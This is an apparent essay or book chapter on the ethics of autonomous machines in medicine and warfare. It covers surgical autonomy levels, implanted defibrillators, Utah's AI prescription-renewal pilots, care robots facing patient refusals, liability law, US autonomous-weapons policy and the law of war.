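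Accuracy per shot can mislead, though. According to *Crimes of Dispassion*, the claim that autonomous weapons would be more humane often depends on an abstract and idealised picture of how armies would use them. If a weapon that rarely errs makes attacks easier to order, it could still kill more people wrongly. Two hundred attacks with an error rate of 20% produce forty wrongful attacks, while a thousand with an error rate of 5% produce fifty. What matters to the crew is the total risk to them, which depends on the navy's policy as well as the gun.

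### Does the argument reach the ward?

Heyns and Asaro were writing about killing. Unlike someone targeted by a weapon, a patient can usually agree to what the robot will do, object while it is doing it and complain afterwards. Few people would say that an infusion pump insults a patient because it can't understand the value of her life.

The dignity argument still has some force in medicine. A robot that accepts a patient's refusal of a drug treats her as entitled to decide. To override her, it would have to act on the assessment that she is not competent to decide for herself. People normally expect whoever makes that assessment to listen to them, understand their fears and be able to justify the decision to them in person. The argument therefore applies much more strongly to a robot that overrides refusals than to one that respects them.

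The patient with low blood sugar is the hardest case, because respecting her refusal could kill her. She would almost certainly rather get glucose from a robot that doesn't understand what is at stake than wait for a nurse who does but arrives too late. The hospital could ask her in the evening, while she is thinking clearly, whether the robot may treat her if she becomes confused and no nurse comes. If she agrees, the robot will be carrying out her own decision, and she fully understands what her life means. Asking in advance isn't possible with someone the hospital has never met, or with a fishing crew.

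Building a robot that really understood would also satisfy the demand for understanding. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, argues that this would create a different wrong. A machine needs human-like capacities to judge morally, and should not fight on its own if it lacks them. But a machine that had them would also have a concept of value much like ours, and it would be cruel to create one in order to send it out to kill and be killed. The cruelty is less obvious on a hospital ward, but a robot that knew what pain was might reasonably want some say in whether it worked every night. People could no longer use a robot simply as equipment once it qualified as a full moral agent.

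### What people think of machines that make moral decisions

Psychologists have tested how widely the public shares the philosophers' unease. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies. Participants in the first six judged how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make morally relevant decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, and they were averse to the machine in all four settings. In two of these studies, the aversion persisted even when the decision turned out well.

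Bigman and Gray also asked participants to rate each decision-maker's ability to think and feel. Participants rated machines low on both, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion. This resembles Véliz's argument, except that participants held machines' limited ability to think against them as well as their inability to feel. The statistical link does not prove that the low ratings caused the aversion, since disliking a machine may also make people less inclined to credit it with a mind.

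The last three studies tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to advice, making them seem more capable of feeling, and making them seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but none easily eliminated the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice leaves the decision to a person, as Corti leaves it to an emergency operator.

More recent results are mixed. In four experiments that Simon Myers and Jim Everett published in 2025, with about 2,600 participants in total, people trusted moral advice less when it came from an artificial adviser than from a human. Even participants who agreed with the machine's advice expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human. Participants also expected machines to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many. This suggests that people are suspicious of machines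 even when the machines only give advice.

Gray also worked with Danica Dillion and others on a study that same year, in which participants compared advice on fifty dilemmas from the language model GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The two results look very different but are compatible, because people can admire advice and still not want its source to have authority over patients or prisoners. Moor's distinction between competence and permission applies here too.

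None of these findings can show by itself that it is wrong for a machine to decide. A majority can be averse to something harmless, and participants who read a short description of a decision do not bear its consequences. Sparrow has used surveys of public hostility to autonomous weapons to support his view that such weapons are evil in themselves. Skerker and colleagues reply that these data are relevant but not conclusive without critical assessment.

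Public attitudes matter more if disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does in Sparrow's weaker version of the dignity argument. If nearly everyone regards being killed by a robot as degrading, an army that uses one knows its enemies will see this as contempt. This kind of disrespect could fade as people got used to the machines, but the wrong that Heyns and Asaro describe would remain.

If a hospital patient does not want a robot to bring her medicine, her objection counts, whatever the majority thinks and even if the robot makes fewer mistakes than the nurses. The hospital can ask her preference before the night round begins.

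## Medical robots

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and shocks the heart if it detects a deadly rhythm. Nobody approves the shock, and nothing in the device represents what the patient wants or what her life is worth. Yet few people think she would be better off without it. Most surgical robots do very little by themselves, though they look much more like a replacement for a doctor.

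### The levels of surgical autonomy

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed a six-level scale of autonomy for medical robots, which lacked a standard scale like the one for cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows commands | Controls every movement | A remote-controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
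| 1: assistance | Guides or steadies the work | Keeps continuous control | A surgical robot that constrains where the surgeon can move a tool |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out one task | Starts the task, watches and intervenes if necessary | A robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Works out strategies and carries one out without close oversight | Chooses or approves the strategy | A powered artificial leg that senses that its wearer wants to move, and adjusts |
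| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor | A robotic trainee that operates under a senior surgeon |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | A "robotic surgeon", which was still science fiction in 2017 |

Yang and colleagues thought some devices had already reached Level 3, but most surgical robots are lower on the scale. In 2024, Audrey Lee and colleagues reviewed the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale that closely follows this one, they put 86% at Level 1, 6% at Level 3 and none higher.

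The levels describe how much the human still does, not how badly a mistake could hurt the patient. Yang and colleagues say that Level 3 means something quite different for a robot that helps in the home than for one that performs surgery. The defibrillator hardly fits the scale, because its task is even narrower than that of a Level 2 stitching robot, yet nobody starts it, watches it or approves what it does.

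Robots near the top of the scale are also harder to regulate. The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine, and a Level 5 robot, or perhaps a Level 4 one, would be a device that practices medicine. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licensed the robot, as it licenses human surgeons. They also warn about cost, citing a survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million by the FDA's usual route and $94 million by premarket approval, the stricter route for high-risk devices.

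### Autonomous surgery

*SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025) describes one of the most advanced experiments so far, in which a robot performed a long stretch of a gallbladder removal. It learned from videos of surgeons operating on pig cadavers (Iversen, 2025, *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*). The robot had to complete 17 tasks, including identifying ducts, placing clips and cutting tissue. One part of its software plans the next step in words, and another turns those words into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the planner can issue a correction.

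The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on, and Kim and colleagues report that nobody had to intervene. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, however, calls the robot "almost" autonomous and mentions that it responded to voice commands from the surgical team.

Eight successes do not establish that the robot is safe. A robot that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The gallbladders also came from dead pigs, whose tissue does not bleed or move with breathing. In 2022, STAR, another robot from the same university, sewed together the cut ends of intestines in living pigs, but it performed only that task, and people supervised it.

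Patients and surgeons make most of the moral decisions about an operation before it starts, such as whether to operate and which risks are worth taking. But some must be made while the patient is unconscious. Suppose the surgeon finds a suspicious growth beside the gallbladder. She could remove it now, without the patient's consent, or close the wound and put him through another operation later.

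A robot that represents only ducts, clips and tissue has no basis for that choice. This is not a serious problem at Levels 2 to 4, because a surgeon is there to choose. A Level 5 robot would have to call a surgeon or represent what the patient had agreed to and what they would probably want. Calling someone is more realistic in an operating theatre than on the night ward, since a hospital can arrange for a surgeon to be nearby and an anaesthetised patient can often wait a few minutes.

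### Devices that act alone in the body

An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin, usually near the collarbone, with a wire running into the heart. A doctor sets how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts. It may first try to interrupt the fast rhythm with a burst of small pulses. If that fails, it charges and delivers a shock. It must act quickly because a heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers instead of pumping. The patient loses consciousness within seconds and will usually die within minutes without treatment.

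An implantable defibrillator has very limited autonomy. It treats one patient, responds to one kind of problem and can only pace or shock the heart. Clinic staff choose its settings before it acts and review its recordings afterward. They can also suspend the shocks by holding a magnet over the patient's chest, but if the patient collapses away from the clinic, nobody nearby is likely to have one.

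People have therefore made the moral decisions in advance, by choosing the settings. The MADIT-RIT trial, reported in 2012, compared three kinds of programming in about 1,500 patients with defibrillators. Under the conventional programming, the device treated heart rates of 170 beats a minute or more after a very short delay. In another group, it treated only rates of 200 or more. Patients in that group received far fewer unnecessary treatments than those with conventional programming, and about half as many died. Doctors had been giving too much weight to the danger of missing a deadly rhythm and too little to the danger of treating a harmless one, and no defibrillator could have detected this mistake.

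A closed-loop insulin system has a similar design but runs day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software predicts the coming level and adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers. In most systems, the user still has to enter her meals. She can supervise the system while awake, but it also works while she sleeps. Too much insulin can kill her, and too little over the years can damage her eyes and kidneys.

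Like the defibrillator, the insulin system works toward a physical target and doesn't represent the patient's interests. But in many systems the patient can change the target. If she lives alone and fears passing out at night, she can choose a slightly higher glucose level and accept a higher risk of health problems later in life. The target then reflects her priorities, though the software processes it only as a number. In Moor's terms, both devices are implicit ethical agents.

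### Software that diagnoses and prescribes

Software that examines patients or prescribes for them raises much the same question as medical robots do, even though it has no body and so is not a robot in the ordinary sense. Its decisions can affect a patient without a clinician checking them first.

In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. A patient whose disease is missed may lose some of her sight before the next screening. The software looks only for signs of disease and doesn't take into account how much she needs her sight for her work. This is acceptable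 because people chose the threshold for referral, and a specialist and the patient decide together on any treatment.

Utah has given software a larger role. In January 2026, it announced a pilot in which a system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software may renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, which people are more likely to abuse.

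The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects or other changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point, and the pharmacist can send a renewal back to one.

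Human supervision is supposed to shrink in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second stage, in which the company samples 10% of cases.

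TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

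So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the software would have granted a renewal that the reviewing physician would not have, at least not yet. A second physician looked at these cases and often agreed with the software's recommendation. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Accepting a renewal if either physician approves is a generous standard, but it allows for disagreement between physicians.

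There are better reasons for caution about these figures. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has arranged an independent review. If the reviewers saw the software's recommendation before deciding, automation bias may have increased their agreement with it. They also relied on the information the software had gathered, so they could not catch a problem the patient had not mentioned. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, which might reveal some of these problems.

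After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician approving every renewal. The results therefore show how often physicians agree with the software, but not what happens to patients when nobody checks it. About three months in, the state's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found weaknesses by deliberately misusing the system, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet.

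The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learnt of the agreement only after the launch, called for the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription requires reassessment and clinical judgement. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle claims that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting prescriptions. Pavelle has a commercial interest in these figures, but some patients do go without their drugs because they cannot reach a doctor, so refusing to let the software act can also harm patients.

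Doctronic's software takes in much more information about the patient than a defibrillator does. If she reports a side effect, the software represents a way the drug is hurting her, and this can change its decision. This meets the definition of an internal moral consideration, at least for her welfare. The software rarely has to deal with a refusal, since patients come to it to ask for a drug. Judging competence is harder, because the original list of drugs includes donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for dementia, and a patient with dementia may give unreliable answers or have a relative answer for her.

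Utah has since let software write new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that began prescribing acne treatments on 5 October. The app scores the acne from a face scan, considers the patient's medical history and chooses from eight creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and in a weekly review afterwards for the next 400. After that, they check at least 10% each month. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so mistakes should usually be minor. That makes acne a better place to start than Doctronic's list, which included blood thinners from the beginning, although the state has since removed two drugs from it.

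State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the dispute over Doctronic, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency said the matter fell outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, spoke of devices "purporting to practice medicine". Yang and colleagues expected this overlap between device and practitioner at the top of their scale, but it has come from a web application, not a robotic surgeon.

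### Care robots and patients who refuse

A care robot that reminds a patient to take her pills leaves the decision to her. According to AZoRobotics, for example, the Andersons' robot backs off when a patient refuses a drug she can safely miss, such as a painkiller.

A monitoring system can interfere with patients more than it appears to. A sensor in the mattress may alert a nurse when a patient gets up, which could prevent a fall, but it also reports every trip to the toilet. The sensor detects only weight, and staff decide whether to install it, whom it alerts and whether to ask the patient first. They also supervise it by responding to its alerts.

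A robot that restrained a patient, for instance by blocking the door or holding her arm, would replace her decision with its own. Force and position sensors could help it avoid bruising her, but they could not show whether anyone had the right to restrain her.

In an informal poll with 325 responses, Robohub asked about Jack, who has had a stroke and tells his care robot to fetch him junk food against his doctor's advice. Another case involved an alcoholic. In both cases, people's attitudes depended partly on who owned the robot. This fits Neely's view that the right behaviour depends on what the robot is for, but people who answer an online poll about robots are hardly a representative sample.

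In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied a case much closer to that of the woman on the ward. They first interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, whose worries about nursing robots centred on autonomy and trust. They then ran four experiments in which a total of 2,150 participants read about a doctor who orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. The nurse was either a human or an advanced robot, and either obeyed the order or respected the patient's refusal.

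Participants were more accepting of nurses who respected the refusal, whether human or robot. They also found forced medication less acceptable when a robot gave it. Three later experiments tested whether something else explained these results. They varied, in turn, whether the story described the nurse as competent or incompetent, whether the patient survived or unexpectedly died of an unrelated cause, and whether the nurse's orders came from a human or from a fully automated chain of command. The results held in all three.

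Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all. Laakasuo and colleagues add that people's reactions also depend on the decision, since participants objected less to a robot that held back than to one that used force. They conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders to uphold principles such as personal autonomy. That conclusion may go beyond their results. A hospital could instruct its robots never to medicate anyone by force, and a robot that refused a doctor's order to do so would still be following the hospital's rules.

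Participants were also judging a story rather than being patients themselves. The right answer may depend on the patient's condition. In earlier research by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, people generally disapproved of care robots that violated a patient's autonomy. How strongly they disapproved depended on whether the robot repeated its request or used force, and on whether the patient had acute schizophrenia or slightly impaired vision.

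### Why few people object to the defibrillator

If a machine must take people into account before it may decide alone whether they live, the implanted defibrillator should be unacceptable. It uses far more force than a sedative injection, and it will shock a fully conscious patient if a broken wire produces a signal that resembles a deadly rhythm. People who accept the device may be inconsistent, or something about it may make it tolerable that it doesn't take the patient into account.

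Consent does not fully explain why people accept defibrillators that deliver shocks on their own. A patient with an implanted defibrillator has agreed to it. A doctor explained the device, she accepted the risk of unnecessary shocks, and she can have it switched off. But people also accept the public defibrillators in airports and gyms, which are used on unconscious strangers. A bystander sticks the pads on the stranger's chest, the machine analyses his heartbeat, and some models then deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button. The stranger has not agreed to this and may even have decided against resuscitation, which the machine has no way to take into account.

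Consent therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In the stranger's case, it matters that nearly everyone in his position would want the shock. The shock affects only him, so the machine does not have to weigh his interests against anyone else's.

This second explanation fails when the patient is already dying of something else. Suppose a woman with an implanted defibrillator has advanced cancer and only days to live. A sudden fatal rhythm might be the gentlest death available to her, but the device will still shock her heart to stop it. Defibrillators that nobody had switched off have repeatedly shocked patients in the last hours of their lives. Many people do object to this, and doctors usually try to prevent it by talking with the patient beforehand and turning off the shocks. The consent she gave years ago is out of date, much as the pharmacy's list was on the ward. The defibrillator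 is acceptable only as long as somebody keeps its settings consistent with what she wants.

The defibrillator's narrow trigger also helps. The device measures the heart's rhythm, which usually determines the right treatment. The patient with low blood sugar is one of the hardest cases on the ward if the robot has to judge whether she is confused. If she agrees in the evening to treatment below a certain glucose level, her case becomes much like the defibrillator's, because the robot needs only an accurate sensor reading and her recorded agreement.

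Without the agreement, the same reading is not enough to justify giving her glucose. It shows that she needs it, but some patients remain lucid at levels that would leave others confused, and a lucid patient may refuse. Without the sensor, the robot would have to judge her condition from her speech and movements, which provide much less information. In either case, the robot would have to make part of the moral decision itself.

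Urgency is another reason to let the defibrillator act alone. A patient in ventricular fibrillation cannot wait for a doctor, so the alternative to treatment by a machine that understands nothing is usually no treatment. But urgency would not justify a guess if the robot had no reliable way to tell whether glucose would help or harm a patient.

Even when all these conditions hold, a moral problem can remain if there is more than one patient. Suppose two patients on the ward have low blood sugar at once, and the robot can reach only one of them in time. Both would clearly benefit from treatment and have agreed to it. Accurate sensor readings are not enough to determine who should come first. If the software sends the robot to the nearest bed, patients close to its charging point will have an advantage that nobody at the hospital decided to give them.

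The hospital could choose a better rule, as it does for human staff. It might send the robot first to the patient in greater danger, or to the one the robot is more likely to save, who may be a different person. To follow either rule, the robot has to represent how each choice would affect each patient and decide where to go by comparing these effects. So it has to use moral considerations even if people have chosen the principle in advance. This problem doesn't arise for the defibrillator because it has only one patient.

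The reasons for letting the defibrillator go ahead do not apply to the woman who refuses the sedative. She has not agreed to the drug, it is unclear whether it would be good for her, and waiting will usually do her no serious harm. The robot does have a narrow trigger, since the list specifies a drug and a time, but it cannot tell whether she wants the injection from the fact that it is two o'clock. It should therefore still withhold the drug by default.

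### Who is liable

When a clinician relies on a machine and a patient is harmed, the patient can usually sue the clinician or the hospital for negligence. If no clinician was involved at the time, the patient can still argue that the hospital chose, set up or maintained the machine carelessly, or that the manufacturer sold a defective product. Which of these claims succeeds depends on the country and the device.

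The US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot sue a manufacturer under state law over the design of a device that has passed FDA premarket approval. Implantable defibrillators go through this process. A patient can still sue if the manufacturer departed from the approved design or if her doctor set the device badly. But if everyone follows the rules and the device harms her anyway, she may have nobody to sue. This resembles a responsibility gap, but it comes from a legal choice about who should bear the cost, not from the machine's autonomy.

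The European Union has moved in the other direction with a new directive, which member states must apply from December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its maker strictly liable for harm from a defect. The woman on the ward would still have to show that the robot was defective. That would be fairly easy if it had failed to detect a clear refusal, and harder if the hospital had never specified how it should respond to one.

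Some companies accept liability voluntarily. The maker of IDx-DR has taken responsibility for its software's diagnoses, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, holds its system to the same standard as a physician. This is a commercial version of the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed for generals, and the insurance gives the insurer a reason to examine how well the software works.

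Doctronic's agreement with Utah makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system, and patients who are harmed keep their usual legal remedies. But the state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the terms. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, discusses this promise. According to TechTarget, Mello finds the agreement unclear about how far Doctronic is accountable if an error injures a patient.

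Under the agreement, the licensing division will also not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided that he relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. In the pilot's later stages, he may never have seen the patient's request or even heard of her, so he might be unable to tell her why she is still taking the drug. His name on the prescription is not enough to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, since he may not understand the software at all.

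## Military robots

A defibrillator shocks a patient for her own good, and she has usually agreed to carry it, but the people a weapon hits neither benefit nor consent. Armed forces instead justify attacks by the law of war, which permits them to kill some people and protects others. If a weapon attacks without supervision, somebody or something still has to distinguish the people who may lawfully be killed from those who are protected.

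### Official definitions

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, the system can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Weapons that an operator watches and can override also count. If a commander orders a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model, the commander has chosen only a type of target, and the weapon selects the particular tank.

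A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may track them, time its shots and steer itself. Some missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, as long as crews use them in ways that make it likely that only the target will be in the seeker's view.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words but emphasises what the user does not know. The ICRC (2026) explains that the weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a generalised target profile, so its user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. An anti-vehicle mine seems to fit this description, but the American directive does not apply to mines.

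Neither definition requires artificial intelligence, and a weapon needs only limited autonomy to meet either. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should also cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At present, a weapon falls outside the category if an officer approves each target on a computer's list, even with only seconds to consider each one.

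### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association criticise this wording as unclear, and the latter notes that the directive never explains "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, says that the phrase requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement hours before the weapon fires.

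The directive's firmer requirements concern design and procedure. Developers must test each weapon against realistic enemies trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Lawyers must review the weapon, and operators must have clear controls for switching it on and off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

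None of this bans any kind of weapon or requires a human to approve each attack. The directive also requires developers only to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective.

The ship's gun might not need the senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks by engaging "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. But a weapon qualifies as operator-supervised only if operators can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and the ship's officers have no time to intervene. The directive also does not explain how to classify equipment with people inside it, such as the boat.

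*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

Another military document anticipates less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg reporters. The doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and it says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

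### Three kinds of weapon and their limits

Navies have used automatic guns against missiles for more than forty years. The American Phalanx uses radar to find and track incoming objects and, in automatic mode, fires without a human command. Land-based Patriot batteries can also engage incoming missiles automatically.

These weapons normally destroy objects with nobody inside, but they can misidentify an aircraft, and human approval does not always prevent the mistake from killing people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as a missile. The battery's crew could have rejected the classification, but they accepted it and fired, killing both airmen.

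Loitering munitions stay in the air while they look for a target. A crew launches Israel's Harpy, for instance, towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, sometimes for hours, until it detects a suitable radar signal, then dives onto the transmitter. The crew chooses the type of target and the area, but may not know which radar it will attack.

A third design, terminal guidance, has become common because of the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, often just before impact. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it so that the drone can finish the attack even if the link fails.

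| Limit | Ship and missile defences | Radar-hunting munitions | Drones that finish an attack without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The crew and their commanders | The unit that launches the munition | The pilot, who picks the target |
| Which situations | Objects that behave like an incoming threat | Any matching radar signal in the search area | The object that the pilot marked |
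| Which actions | Track and fire | Search, dive and explode | Steer and explode |
| For how long | Until the crew switch off automatic mode | Until it finds a radar or runs out of fuel | Usually a matter of seconds |
| Whether a human can revoke the action | The crew can stop firing, but may have only seconds | Nobody can, in the basic version | Nobody can after the link fails |

Under the American definitions, a drone is semi-autonomous if it finishes an attack on a target its pilot marked, and autonomous if it loses its link and then searches for a target of its own. The two cases can look identical from the ground, so reports of autonomous attacks are hard to check.

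The use of terminal guidance is well documented. In a March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. She did not find that Ukraine was using fully autonomous weapons. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. It said that some of the drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to complete the mission along a planned route. The attack certainly happened, but this account of how the drones worked comes from the security service itself.

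Claims that drones choose their own victims have weaker support. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link, but it did not clearly establish that any had selected and killed people in that mode. Even in late 2026, public information often does not show how far humans were involved in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

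### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Three of its rules matter most here.

*Distinction* requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they surrender, are captured, or are too wounded or ill to fight.

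*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker expects the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Commanders have to compare the two without a common unit, using what they know at the time.

*Precautions* are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and times that reduce the harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

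People can make some of these judgements before they activate a weapon, but the facts may change before it strikes.

| Question | What people can judge beforehand | What can change before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object military? | Which types of object the weapon may attack | Whether this object is really of that type |
| Is the person a lawful target? | Which forces are the enemy's | Whether this fighter has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight |
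| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | Who is usually in the area, and how much the target matters | Whether a civilian has entered the area, or an earlier strike has already disabled the target |
| Can the attacker reduce the harm? | Which weapon, place and time to choose, and whether to give a warning | Whether to call off the attack |

Suppose a unit sends a munition to destroy a radar on a bare hilltop at night. The officers have good reason to expect no civilians there, and they will probably still be right an hour later. If the radar is on a lorry, however, the enemy may by then have parked it beside a village school, where it would emit the same signal as it did on the hilltop.

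Recognizing surrender depends even more on what is happening at the moment. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The operators saw this on their screens, dropped him a note with instructions to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. They could not have known that morning that this man would surrender, so they could not have put it in an order. A weapon programmed to attack people in Russian uniform would probably have killed him.

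Governments disagree about how close to an attack people must make the legal judgements about it. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the law binds people, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal judgements if its users can comply with the law when they employ it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) holds that the law requires people to make assessments specific to the context. Both positions leave the duty with people. An officer who activates a weapon for ten minutes over an empty sea can plausibly satisfy either, but it is harder to see how anybody could assess the context of an attack that might happen anywhere in a city within the next six hours.

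### The small boat

These rules apply to the ship in the strait only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, its crew may use force in self-defence if that force is necessary and proportionate to the threat.

In a war, if the boat is packed with explosives and steering for the ship, its crew are taking part in the fighting and the ship may fire on them. If it carries fishermen, the principle of distinction forbids the ship to target them. Proportionality concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, so it does not allow the officers to trade the fishermen's lives for the sailors'. It would apply if shots at an attacker might hit other fishing boats behind it.

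The hardest part is therefore verification. Suppose 2,000 boats turn towards the ship and ignore its radio calls, and ten of them are attackers. Suppose also that the gun's classifier detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless boats. It will flag nine attackers and about 40 harmless boats, so roughly four in five of the boats the gun fires on will be harmless. If half of the 2,000 boats were attackers, the same classifier would flag 900 attackers and 20 harmless boats. Whether the gun can be left in automatic mode thus depends as much on the traffic in the strait as on the quality of the classifier.

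The officers can assess that traffic before they switch on automatic mode. They could take a wider route, fire warning flares, or limit automatic fire to objects much faster than any boat. The newer version of Phalanx can also engage small boats, and its infrared camera lets operators identify a boat by sight before firing. If the captain leaves the gun free to fire on boats in a strait full of fishermen, that decision is the most serious mistake, and the captain makes it well before the boat turns.

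Human crews have mistakenly let attackers get close and mistakenly fired on civilians. In October 2000, two men blew up a small boat alongside the American destroyer Cole in Aden harbour, killing 17 sailors. In July 2012, guards on an American supply ship near Dubai fired a heavy machine gun at a fishing boat, killing one Indian fisherman and wounding three. The navy said the boat's crew had ignored warnings, but survivors said they had received none.

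### Would robots break the law less often than soldiers?

Arkin's defence of armed robots starts from such mistakes. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots need not protect themselves, so they could hold their fire until they were surer of a target. They would not feel fear or anger, would be less prone to ignoring evidence that contradicts what they expect, and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Robots working beside soldiers could report any crimes they observed, which might discourage the soldiers from committing them.

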